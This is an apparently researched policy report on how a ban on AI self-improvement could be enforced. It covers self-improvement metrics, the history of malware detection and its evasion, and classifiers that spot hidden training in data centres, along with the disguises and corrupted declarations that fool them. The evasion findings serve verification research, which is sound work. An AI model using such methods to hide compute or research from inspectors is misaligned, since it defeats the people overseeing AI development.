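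METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it. The public data give an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to settle the question, and a court could not reliably use such data to apply criminal penalties at exactly 2.

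### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress. According to Decrypt, its internal capability index had risen steadily, even though AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organisational investment. But The News International reported on November 29 that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

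The two statements are compatible because the October report was about whether progress had become faster, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about what had produced it. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company could need more and more help from AI just to keep the same pace. Its index would climb at a steady rate while a growing part of each year's gain came from AI. It is also possible that something changed between the two statements, or that he was speaking loosely.

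DeepMind and METR also may not have measured the same thing when they measured speed. Each relied on a company's internal index, and outsiders can't put the two on a common scale. DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Some of Anthropic's 26 percent led by AI might fall within that 88 percent, since a person still corrects Claude's course on tasks it "leads," so the figures don't necessarily show that DeepMind has much less automation.

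The October report provides good evidence against using the share of code written by AI as a legal test. AI was writing most of the code at two companies, but one found that its progress had doubled and the other found no increase.

### Defining self-improvement by a tipping point

A definition could ignore speed and ask whether the improvements feed on themselves. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow. His version is

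$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way, and $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system after review, testing and training. The same gain also uses up the easier discoveries, and $\sigma$ is how much this lowers productivity. If the formula's value is above 1, a small gain leads to larger ones in later cycles; if it is below 1, the gain's effect fades.

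Suppose that a small gain could raise productivity by 3 percent, that the company realises half of this benefit ($\chi = 0.5$), and that further progress becomes 2 percent harder. Then $\mathcal{R}_{AI} = 0.5 \times 3/2 = 0.75$, and an extra 100 units of improvement lead to 75 in the next cycle, then 56, then 42. If the company speeds up its reviews and realises 80 percent of the benefit, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ rises to 1.2, and the same 100 units lead to 120, then 144. The AI is no more intelligent than before, and people can remain involved throughout, since $\chi$ depends on how well the whole organisation works.

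The formula does not include the overall pace of research. A company that hires more people and buys more chips may progress very quickly with a number below 1, and a company that has just passed 1 may look ordinary. METR's doubling alone is therefore not enough to determine whether Anthropic is above or below 1.

In Burtsev's model, the delay $\tau$ before an improvement returns in a new system limits how fast gains can grow. However quickly people work, an extra gain cannot grow at a rate above $\ln \mathcal{R}_{AI}/\tau$. If $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the gain would take at least 1.9 years to double. Growth can also stop on its own as discoveries get harder.

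A rule applied to one company at a time could miss the tipping point. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the combined number is 1.1, which is above the tipping point of 1.

Forethought's condition for a software intelligence explosion also depends on whether feedback outweighs difficulty. If AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, progress accelerates when each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software performance. Burtsev's condition can apply earlier, while people still do much of the work, and it accounts for what is lost on the way to the next model. METR has also published notes on the economics of the question, including Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham's July 2026 summary of their work on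 when acceleration could sustain itself.

As a legal test, the reproduction number tracks the danger more closely than the other measures, but nobody can currently calculate it. Burtsev acknowledges that existing evaluations don't identify how much a better research AI speeds up later research. An inspector would have to estimate $a$, $\chi$, $\sigma$ and the delay over several generations of models, as well as the flow of ideas between companies. Anthropic removed much of the relevant information from METR's assessment, including rates of algorithmic progress and the location of bottlenecks.

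#### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Burtsev also cites 2026 work that separates bounded self-refinement from open-ended research loops, a distinction that may be easier for a drafter to use. Anthropic runs a test of the bounded kind, in which Claude tries to rewrite a small model's training program to run faster, with the goal and scoring fixed beforehand. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The gain is large, but there is a limit to how fast the program can get, and Claude doesn't choose what to work on next.

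Other work falls in between. In an April 2026 experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Whether a ban on open-ended loops covered such work would depend on who set the goal. An auditor could check a company's records to find out, but that might no longer be enough once people began approving goals that an AI had suggested.

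### Whether people still understand the research

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing the people instead of the AI. The audits would check whether the people who approve the work understand it. The Beijing scientists' red line requires human approval, and Anthropic's definition of "leads" requires a person to approve the output but not to understand it.

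An independent auditor would select a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The people being questioned couldn't use AI during the meeting. As a group, they would need to thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how they carried out the work, and to know the findings well. They wouldn't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field knows.

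If they failed, they would have to stop developing that work, and any release that depended on it, until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its permission to release models and have to withdraw affected ones. Staff could appeal.

The proposal addresses a real trend. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and they quote an OpenAI researcher who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". But a team could pass every audit while its research went ten times faster, so the method can't enforce a limit on speed. It also needs examiners who can recognise a rehearsed answer.

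### What an inspector could use now

The share of code written by AI is the easiest figure to check, since an inspector can count it from a company's records, but it is too weakly related to progress to justify a prohibition. Time horizons are more useful because an outside tester can measure them without relying on the developer's judgment, provided the tester has enough long tasks and has access to the developer's internal models as well as its public ones.

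The share of tasks led by AI could become a reasonable reporting measure if inspectors drew the sample and graded it themselves. Neither this measure nor comprehension audits need new science, and the audits produce a decision about a particular piece of work. For both, inspectors would need the right to see internal documents and question staff. METR had such access only by agreement, and midway through its assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

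Estimates of acceleration can justify a closer look at a company, but their margin of error is too wide to separate legal from illegal research. The most practical data in METR's work for drawing that line may be the dates when internal models became available to most employees. A company can't easily misstate a date that thousands of people know, and a rule about which models researchers may use, such as Ban RSI's, would need a record of these dates.

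## Recognising a forbidden program: the record of malware detection

Antivirus companies have built automatic detectors since the 1980s to block malware, which is software written to harm the people whose computers it runs on. Unlike an inspector with legal powers, who can read a company's records and question its staff, a detector can examine only the program, and often has to decide within seconds whether to let it run. Cohen proved early on that no detector can be right about every program, but the companies only needed to be right about most of the programs people encounter.

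### Signatures

The early products searched files for signatures. When a company obtained a new virus, its analysts picked out a sequence of bytes or instructions that appeared in the virus and, they hoped, in nothing else. They added it to a database, customers downloaded the update, and the scanner flagged any file that contained the sequence. Some signatures are instead hashes, short numbers calculated from a whole file that in practice identify only that file.

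Matching a signature is a syntactic property of a file. A scanner can check it quickly, but a match is only indirect evidence of what the file would do. Christodorescu and Jha (2004) demonstrated this by accident while writing *Testing Malware Detectors*. They included several scanners' signatures in the paper, and when one of the two researchers saved the draft, the antivirus program on that computer flagged the document as infected and quarantined it.

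A scanner misses a program that behaves exactly like a known virus but lacks the stored sequence. In a letter published in Virus Bulletin as *AV Testing SANS virus creation* (2006), antivirus researchers admitted that scanners were much better at finding known viruses than unknown ones, and that this left vendors always "playing second" to the malware's author. A vendor needs a sample before it can write a signature, so somebody else usually encounters the virus first. A signature for AI training could likewise recognise a copy of a known training program, but not a new program that did the same job.

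### Scanners tested on altered programs

Christodorescu and Jha tested how well three commercial scanners detected variants of malware that the scanners could already detect. They made altered versions of eight known malicious programs that still did everything the originals did, and ran the scanners on them. For four of the programs, they also compared each scanner's miss rate with the length of its signature for that program.

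In five of those twelve pairings, the signature was the entire text of the malicious program, and the scanner missed 75 to 100 percent of the altered versions. In the other seven, the signature covered 3 to 41 percent of the text, and the scanner missed 5 to 85 percent. But a harmless program is very unlikely to contain a long signature by chance, so vendors had to trade false negatives against false positives each time they wrote a signature.

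Certification tests at the time did not measure this weakness. Laboratories required a scanner to detect every virus on a list of those in circulation and at least 90 percent of a larger collection of known malware. A scanner could pass and still miss nearly every variant. Virus Bulletin's *Real-world testing of email anti-virus solutions* (2007) similarly complained that even a slightly old set of samples let vendors claim considerably higher accuracy than their products provided. A regulator who certified a detector by testing it on last year's forbidden training runs would have the same problem.

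Researchers responded with detectors that analysed what code meant. Such a detector uses a template describing a behaviour, such as a program copying its own file to another place, instead of a fixed sequence. It relies on static analysis, which examines a program without running it. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) tested one template detector and four commercial scanners on three worms, malicious programs that spread across networks by themselves. All five recognised the original worms. After the researchers altered the worms without breaking them, the scanners failed in 8 of 12 scanner-worm pairings, and the template detector missed all three worms.

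These figures come from only three worms, which Moser and colleagues had altered to defeat analysis, so they are not estimates of how often detectors fail in ordinary use. They show that a definition closer to behaviour is not necessarily harder to evade if the detector still has to work out the behaviour from the code. Moser and colleagues considered flagging every program that looked deliberately scrambled, but companies also scramble legitimate software to protect their intellectual property. The researchers concluded that defenders also had to watch programs run.

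### Watching programs run

Antivirus companies were already adding methods that did not need an exact match. Heuristics are rules of thumb that score a file on suspicious features, so a scanner can flag a program that nobody has seen before. Another method runs the program in a sandbox for a few minutes and records what it does. This avoids much of the trouble with altered code, but a program that causes harm only later will pass.

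Behaviour monitoring continues to observe the program on the customer's own computer. The product lets it start and intervenes if it does something typical of malware, such as rapidly encrypting the user's documents. Some products can then reverse the changes. In AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026), carried out in January, some products decided when a file was downloaded, while others reacted only to symptoms such as contact with a server that criminals use to control infected devices. Waiting for symptoms provides better evidence but gives the program more time to do damage.

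Hostile programs are also harder to observe than ordinary ones. In *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar examined tools that track how data moves through a running program. They found the approach quite robust for detecting attacks on harmless software, but it faced many difficulties when the software itself might be malicious.

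### Learned detectors

Many detectors now use machine learning. A vendor trains a model on a very large number of files it has labelled harmful or harmless, and the model scores new ones. Nobody has to write a definition of malware, because the model finds whatever features separate the two groups. Some of those features may have little to do with harm.

Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, reported a serious failure of this kind in July 2019. It tested a learned detector sold by Cylance, which had promoted its AI as an improvement on signatures. When Skylight altered malicious programs in a way that left them working, the detector let through all ten of the most common from May 2019 and nearly 90 percent of a larger set of 384. Cylance replied that the flaw affected only one component of its product, in certain circumstances, and issued a fix.

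Learned detectors also raise false alarms. *Details of False Alarms* (2026), from the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, lists the harmless programs that consumer products flagged in March and the name each product gave to the supposed threat. Six of Sophos's 19 false alarms had the label "Generic ML", and six of Malwarebytes's 23 had labels that referred to AI or machine learning. The list doesn't show whether learned methods make more mistakes than others, because it omits correct detections.

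Labels such as "Generic ML" would be a problem in law enforcement because they don't identify what in a program triggered the detection. A developer whose program is wrongly flagged has nothing specific to dispute and can't find out in advance whether the next version will pass. When a signature wrongly matches a program, an engineer can point to the matching bytes and explain why they are harmless.

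### When forbidden cases are rare

Suppose that data centres run a million jobs, of which 100 are forbidden, and that a detector correctly classifies 99 percent of forbidden jobs and 99 percent of permitted ones. It flags 99 of the forbidden jobs and 9,999 of the 999,900 permitted ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its 10,098 alarms are correct.

In symbols, let $F$ mean that a job is forbidden and $A$ that the detector raises an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

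$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{P(F)\,P(A \mid F)}{P(F)\,P(A \mid F) + P(\text{not } F)\,P(A \mid \text{not } F)} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0098.$$

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) used the same numbers for a medical test, then applied the reasoning to a hypothetical small office whose computers produced a million log records a day. If the office had two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, 2 in every 100,000 records would come from an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

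Catching more intrusions barely makes a detector's alarms more reliable. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, if a detector caught 70 percent of intrusions, 58 percent of its alarms would still be correct. Axelsson therefore considered false alarms the limiting factor. He cited studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most operators would have lost all faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

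A detector with many false alarms can still narrow a search. In the data-centre example, inspectors would have about 10,000 jobs to examine instead of a million, and would miss only one forbidden job. If they then applied a second test that was also 99 percent accurate, with errors unrelated to the first test's, about 98 forbidden and 100 permitted jobs would remain, so about half the alarms would be real.

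Real detectors often make the same mistakes, however. In March, 15 of the 20 products that AV-Comparatives tested flagged a harmless software package called Thinkgrinder. Some of these products share a detection engine, and the laboratory says that vendors increasingly assume a file must be malware because other vendors flag it. Checking a file with a second, similar detector may therefore add very little evidence.

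*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to act on alarms, since acting on every one is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting is risky with malware, which can do damage in minutes. A large training run lasts for weeks, so a regulator would have more time to investigate an alarm before ordering anyone to stop.

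### Results in 2026

Modern products combine all these methods, and AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) measured how much the later ones add. In March the laboratory tested 20 consumer products on 10,000 recent malicious programs, chosen to represent those spreading among users. Each product scanned the files offline and then online, where it could consult its maker's servers. The laboratory then ran any program the product had not detected. The table gives the number of malicious programs that got through each stage and the number of false alarms in a separate set of harmless files.

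| Product | Missed offline | Missed online | Not stopped when run | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 880 | 320 | 21 | 14 |
| Kaspersky | 790 | 220 | 3 | 2 |
| F-Secure | 140 | 90 | 2 | 19 |
| Panda | 4,390 | 1,180 | 83 | 54 |

If it hadn't watched programs run, the average product would have missed about 15 times as many malicious programs. Panda did badly on both missed malware and false alarms, so a high rate of false alarms doesn't guarantee good protection. F-Secure stopped one more malicious program than Kaspersky but raised 17 more false alarms, so AV-Comparatives gave it a lower award.

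Another laboratory, the German institute AV-TEST, found even fewer errors. In *The best security solutions for Windows 11*, Selinger (2026) reports that 8 of 14 products caught all of the more than 12,000 malicious samples used in March and April. Thirteen of the 14 flagged at most two of 1.5 million harmless applications. In May and June, products stopped an average of 99.9 percent of 224 attacks with brand-new malware, according to AV-TEST's *Product Review and Certification Report* (2026).

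Two false alarms in 1.5 million is a rate about 7,500 times lower than the 1 percent in the data-centre example. At that rate, nearly 99 percent of the alarms in the example would be real. Axelsson's arithmetic therefore doesn't rule out useful automatic detection, but the false alarm rate has to be very low, and antivirus companies took decades to get it that low.

Test results probably overstate how well the products work. Laboratories can only use harmless files they have collected, which are unlikely to include a program that one company wrote for its own staff. The samples of new attacks are also small. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) used 212 cases and warns that a perfect score does not mean protection against every threat. A product that blocked all 212 could easily have a true miss rate of 1 percent.

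A single false alarm can also cause serious disruption. In April 2010 a faulty update to McAfee's antivirus software flagged an essential Windows file as a virus, and computers around the world began restarting repeatedly. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations. If a detector could stop training runs, someone would need to be able to overrule it quickly.

#### Malware written with AI

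Even when attackers can evade detection, it makes more work for them, because a program that evades it may soon stop working. Vendors keep some detection rules on their own servers, where attackers cannot easily study them. AI reduces the attackers' work. Selinger writes that it has sped up their production of malware, and that security companies now use it too.

Google reported in November 2025 that it had found malicious programs that consulted a language model while running. Some were still experiments, but Russian military hackers had used one against targets in Ukraine. *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), a press release about another AV-Comparatives test, says that in September 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-linked group that had used Claude to automate up to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. The AV-Comparatives test simulated attacks with several stages, and 11 of 14 business products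 passed.

The high scores from the spring suggest that AI had not yet overwhelmed consumer products. They are weaker evidence about the end of the year, because AI models have improved considerably since then and the tests mostly used malware that was already widespread.

### Permission lists and code signing

All the methods so far let a program run unless something about it looks wrong. With a permission list, the computer runs only approved programs, usually identified by their hashes or publishers. The computer can easily check whether a file is on the list, and it blocks new viruses as well as old ones because neither have been approved. Australia's signals intelligence agency used to estimate that four measures, including permission lists, could have prevented at least 85 percent of the targeted intrusions it dealt with.

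Lists of known programs also reduce false alarms in ordinary antivirus products. AV-Comparatives notes that false alarms can rise when a computer is offline, because the product can't check the list on the vendor's server. Reliance on these lists affects new software most. Some vendors have defended false alarms by saying that a program was too new and still waiting for approval.

Code signing helps establish who published a program. The publisher uses a secret key to produce a digital signature, which is different from the signatures in a scanner's database. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if the program has changed since the publisher signed it. Computers can then trust updates from a known publisher without adding every new version to a list.

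A digital signature gives no information about what a program does. In 2020, about 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update that carried the company's genuine signature but contained code that intruders had hidden in it. Signing does give investigators a name to start from, and it lets a computer reject all software from a publisher that has abused users' trust.

A permission list would work best in a data centre used only to answer customers' questions, since it runs a small number of programs that rarely change. It would work badly in a research laboratory, where engineers write new code every day. Approving general tools such as PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, would not solve this, because the same software trains both small permitted models and huge forbidden ones.

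### How training runs differ from malware

Security companies deal with hundreds of thousands of new malicious files a day, and sending one to another computer costs almost nothing. By contrast, a frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies can afford, and occupies thousands of chips for weeks in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

An inspector can therefore start with the largest sites and ignore nearly everything else. If 1 in 10 jobs at those sites were forbidden, instead of 1 in 10,000, about 92 percent of the alarms from the same 99 percent accurate detector would be real.

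Disguise may also be more expensive for a training run than for a virus. In the tests by Moser and colleagues, altered programs that did a lot of calculation took about 50 percent longer to run. A virus writer can ignore the slowdown because the victims own the computers. If disguise slowed a $400 million training run as much, the developer would pay for roughly $200 million of extra computing. The actual cost would depend on the disguise and on what the detector measured.

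Other differences favour the developer. People who install antivirus software want it to work, but the owner of a data centre may be the party that a training detector is meant to catch. Antivirus companies also have millions of samples to learn from, and they add more whenever a new virus gets through. A regulator would have few or no examples of forbidden training runs, and the first one the detector missed might produce the model that the ban was meant to prevent.

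## Recognising forbidden work in a data centre

A regulator who can't trust a data centre's owner can still measure the machines. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because large-scale AI needs so much equipment. The harder task is workload classification, which means inferring from outside measurements what kind of job a computer is running.

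### What an observer can see

| Observation | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | The most computation the site could do | What the chips are doing |
| Power draw | When the chips are busy, and the rhythm of their work | How many operations they perform |
| Network traffic | How much data enters and leaves, and how closely the chips work together | What encrypted data contains |
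| Memory use | Whether a job holds the extra numbers that training keeps for each weight | Whether it is simply a large inference job |
| Running time | Whether a job lasts long enough to be a large training run | Whether it is one job or many |
| Billing records | Who rented chips, how many and for how long | What the customer ran |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods suggests that inspectors could visit a site to count chips, check them for tampering and install cameras. Counting is crude, but it can show that a site has too few chips for a given computation. In 30 days, 10,000 H100 chips running at full theoretical speed could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, or twice that at 8 bits. An inspector who was sure of the count could therefore rule out a run of 10^26 operations at that site in that period without examining the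 programs.

### How a classifier recognises training

Training a model on a piece of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it, because training also requires computing how to change the weights. When many chips train one model, they have to exchange results about once a second, and their power draw drops by around 30 percent during each exchange.

To build a classifier, researchers record sensor readings from jobs they have labelled, cut the recordings into short windows and reduce each window to a set of numbers, such as average power and how regularly it varies. Many studies use a random forest, in which hundreds of decision trees vote on the type of job. Researchers then test the classifier on recordings that weren't used to train it.

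Tang, Chen and colleagues released recordings of 3,430 jobs, covering 26 kinds of neural network, in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022). A random forest correctly identified the kind of network up to 93 percent of the time from a minute of readings by seven sensors on each chip. The best result from a job's first minute was 83 percent, perhaps because different jobs load their data in similar ways. The aim was to help operators run their computers efficiently, so nobody disguised a job. All the jobs were training runs, so the results don't show how well a classifier separates training from inference.

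Three studies tested ways to recognise the work running in a data centre, including jobs that the researchers had disguised. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings, taken once a second, that Nvidia chips report about themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip, so the signal bypassed software that the operator controlled. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole facility.

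| Study | Data | Classes | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | Training or not | 98.2% accurate | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second recordings | Training, inference or non-AI work | 97% accurate on ordinary recordings | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power | Training or inference | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute windows detected, but 87% of runs within a day |

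The 43 percent comes from a disguise that the researchers designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the detector, and that the final detector had never seen. But when disguised jobs used several chips, Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of them. This is encouraging because frontier training uses thousands of chips, although their largest tests used eight. Their detector also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of permitted jobs, which would mean about 30,000 false alarms per million.

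The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The disguise that worked best against the facility meter needed 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model, though Kimpson and colleagues measured this only on a very small model. A determined government might still accept such losses. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart warned that many methods of this kind looked easy to fool by anyone willing to lose perhaps 20 percent in speed, which they thought the relevant actors could accept. The 2026 measurements suggest that the loss is often greater, but they cover only the disguises that researchers thought to try.

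The meter in the facility study detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so lawful work with a similar rhythm, such as running a model on a large batch of test questions, could also trigger it. Kimpson and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on a real facility with many chips.

### Comparing the work with a declaration

A regulator with no examples of forbidden training runs could instead record permitted work and flag anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 GPU with 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector learned only from recordings of inference and idle time. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically after three seconds.

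The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if 10,000 chips each had a monitor with that rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would need to combine evidence from many chips before investigating.

The detector also depends on complete, accurate recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the detector raised an alarm during nearly all idle time, so an inspector would soon notice the mistake. Corrupt recordings were more dangerous because the detector could miss hidden training without raising any false alarms on permitted work.

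Recognising training is also different from measuring how much of it took place, which is what a compute threshold requires. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham 2026), the researchers define

$$\beta = \frac{\text{most hidden operations that the power record cannot rule out}}{\text{operations the machine could perform at its declared precision}}.$$

A small $\beta$ means that the meter could miss only a little hidden work. On A100 chips, $\beta$ was 1.16 in the worst case, so the meter could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's declared capacity. An operator could actually hide work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity. Energy is a poor measure of computation because the energy used per operation varies widely, so power readings alone can't enforce a limit such as 10^26 operations. With much more access, including the right to re-run the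 declared work under observed conditions, $\beta$ fell to 0.059.

### When most of training is inference

Reinforcement learning makes classification harder because generating the model's attempts is inference. *History Rhymes* (2025), a paper on making this kind of training faster, reports that generating attempts took 84 percent of the processing time for a coding model and 91 percent for a mathematics model. When the models could write longer responses, the share exceeded 95 percent, leaving less than 5 percent for everything else, including updating the weights.

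The classifiers described above rely heavily on those updates. Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp used contained at least one complete update, and Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained one. By that definition, most five-second windows from a reinforcement learning run might not count as training. The reported accuracies may therefore be a poor guide to how well the classifiers would detect reinforcement learning.

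Training still differs from serving customers in some ways. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a training system launches its attempts in batches and often repeats the same tasks, while customers' requests arrive on their own schedule. Training also keeps changing the model, which usually stays the same over many requests when it serves customers. An inspector might look for new weights arriving at the machines that generate text, but would need information about the network or memory as well as power.

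*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. It may also be the wrong boundary for a ban on self-improvement. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes a possible loop in which a model uses extra computation to produce better answers and its successor is trained to produce them without it. In such a loop, a rule that exempted inference would exempt much of the computation that produced the improvement.

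### Research looks like other computing

Detecting AI research is harder still. An AI agent that designs a new training method and one that designs a shopping website are both running inference, perhaps on the same model and the same chips. An experiment to make a model safer can use the same amounts of power and memory as one to make it more capable. Telling these cases apart requires a person or a program to read the work.

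Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce with classifiers based on chip activity. Many experiments are also too small to find reliably. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to test them on bigger clusters, which inspectors can monitor.

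Scher proposes that AI systems review research code on monitored machines and check the content of inference for signs of restricted work. Inspectors could also examine large training runs for methods developed since the ban began. A secret laboratory that invented a better method might then be unable to use it on the largest clusters. None of this is ready. Inspectors would have to know that the code they saw was the code that ran, and that the AI reviewer was competent and had not been deceived.

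In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies classify their own computing jobs. A company would log each job's user, chips, running time, model and data. AI and human reviewers would classify each job by whether it improved AI capabilities, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Attempts generated during reinforcement learning would count as internal inference, which reviewers would classify by its purpose. Classifying by purpose avoids the need to separate training from inference, but the whole system then depends on how "capabilities" is defined. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and admit that a precise definition is hard to give.

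They believe that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That could be enough to slow an industry down, but it is a large margin for a ban. If a company had the equivalent of a million H100s, 6 percent would be 60,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks at 40 percent utilisation.

### Proposals for verifying training rules

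Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the work an operator declares is genuine and permitted, and that nobody is doing undeclared work at a known or hidden data centre.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, offered an early plan for both. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep enough records to prove how training had produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips. This would establish what a training run had involved. The saved weights might also show that a model had changed, even if most of the work was inference. However, the plan needs a new method of proving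 that a training record is genuine, and monitoring software that the chip's owner can't tamper with. Kimpson and colleagues say such software does not yet exist.

Companies that rent chips already reveal a good deal to their cloud provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) considers having providers verify customers' identities, classify their workloads and account for the computing they used. Billing records could establish an upper limit on the computation a customer had bought from one provider. Finding out what the customer did with it depends on a classifier, and Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that this kind of enforcement fails if customers can disguise training. The arrangement also provides no independent check on a company such as Google, which trains frontier models in its own data centres. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly finds that commercial platforms already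 have many of the tools that proposals for governing inference rely on, but that these work less well against capable organisations that don't cooperate.

Some newer proposals would have inspectors repeat the work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system for rival countries that could be retrofitted to existing data centres. Network devices would record traffic, and each country would re-run declared jobs on computers it trusted and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device for recording the data entering and leaving a data centre. The comparison is most useful if repeated calculations match exactly, because an operator could otherwise blame any difference on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes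 that modern inference software can produce bit-for-bit identical results, provided the inspector knows the relevant settings.

Repeating a job can establish that it ran as declared, but not that the chips did nothing else. To detect undeclared work, Baker and colleagues suggest adding up the declared work and comparing the sum with a total estimated from sensors such as power meters. The A100 measurements, which Baker helped to make a year later, show how imprecise that estimate can be without further access.

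*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is more optimistic. It concludes that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. One of its schemes would first require building and installing special verification hardware. Hidden data centres would remain a problem for any of these systems. Scher considers them the hardest challenge and would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find them.

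### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

A regulator could also ask chipmakers to build hardware that blocks forbidden work. The closest precedent is a limiter that Nvidia put on some of its graphics cards in 2021. Gamers were struggling to buy cards, partly because cryptocurrency miners, who earn the currency by performing huge numbers of calculations, wanted them too. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that Nvidia would make its new RTX 3060 less attractive to miners and sell them a separate product. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060* reported that the card would detect mining for Ethereum, a leading cryptocurrency, and run it at about half speed.

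An Nvidia spokesman said the design prevented anyone from removing the RTX 3060's limiter on Ethereum mining, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that within weeks Nvidia accidentally switched the limiter off on some machines by releasing software that contained code meant for internal use. Nvidia later restored the limiter and, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, extended it to newly made cards of three other models.

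The limiter lasted little more than a year. Mining software had recovered much of the lost speed by August 2021, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which left the limiter without its original target.

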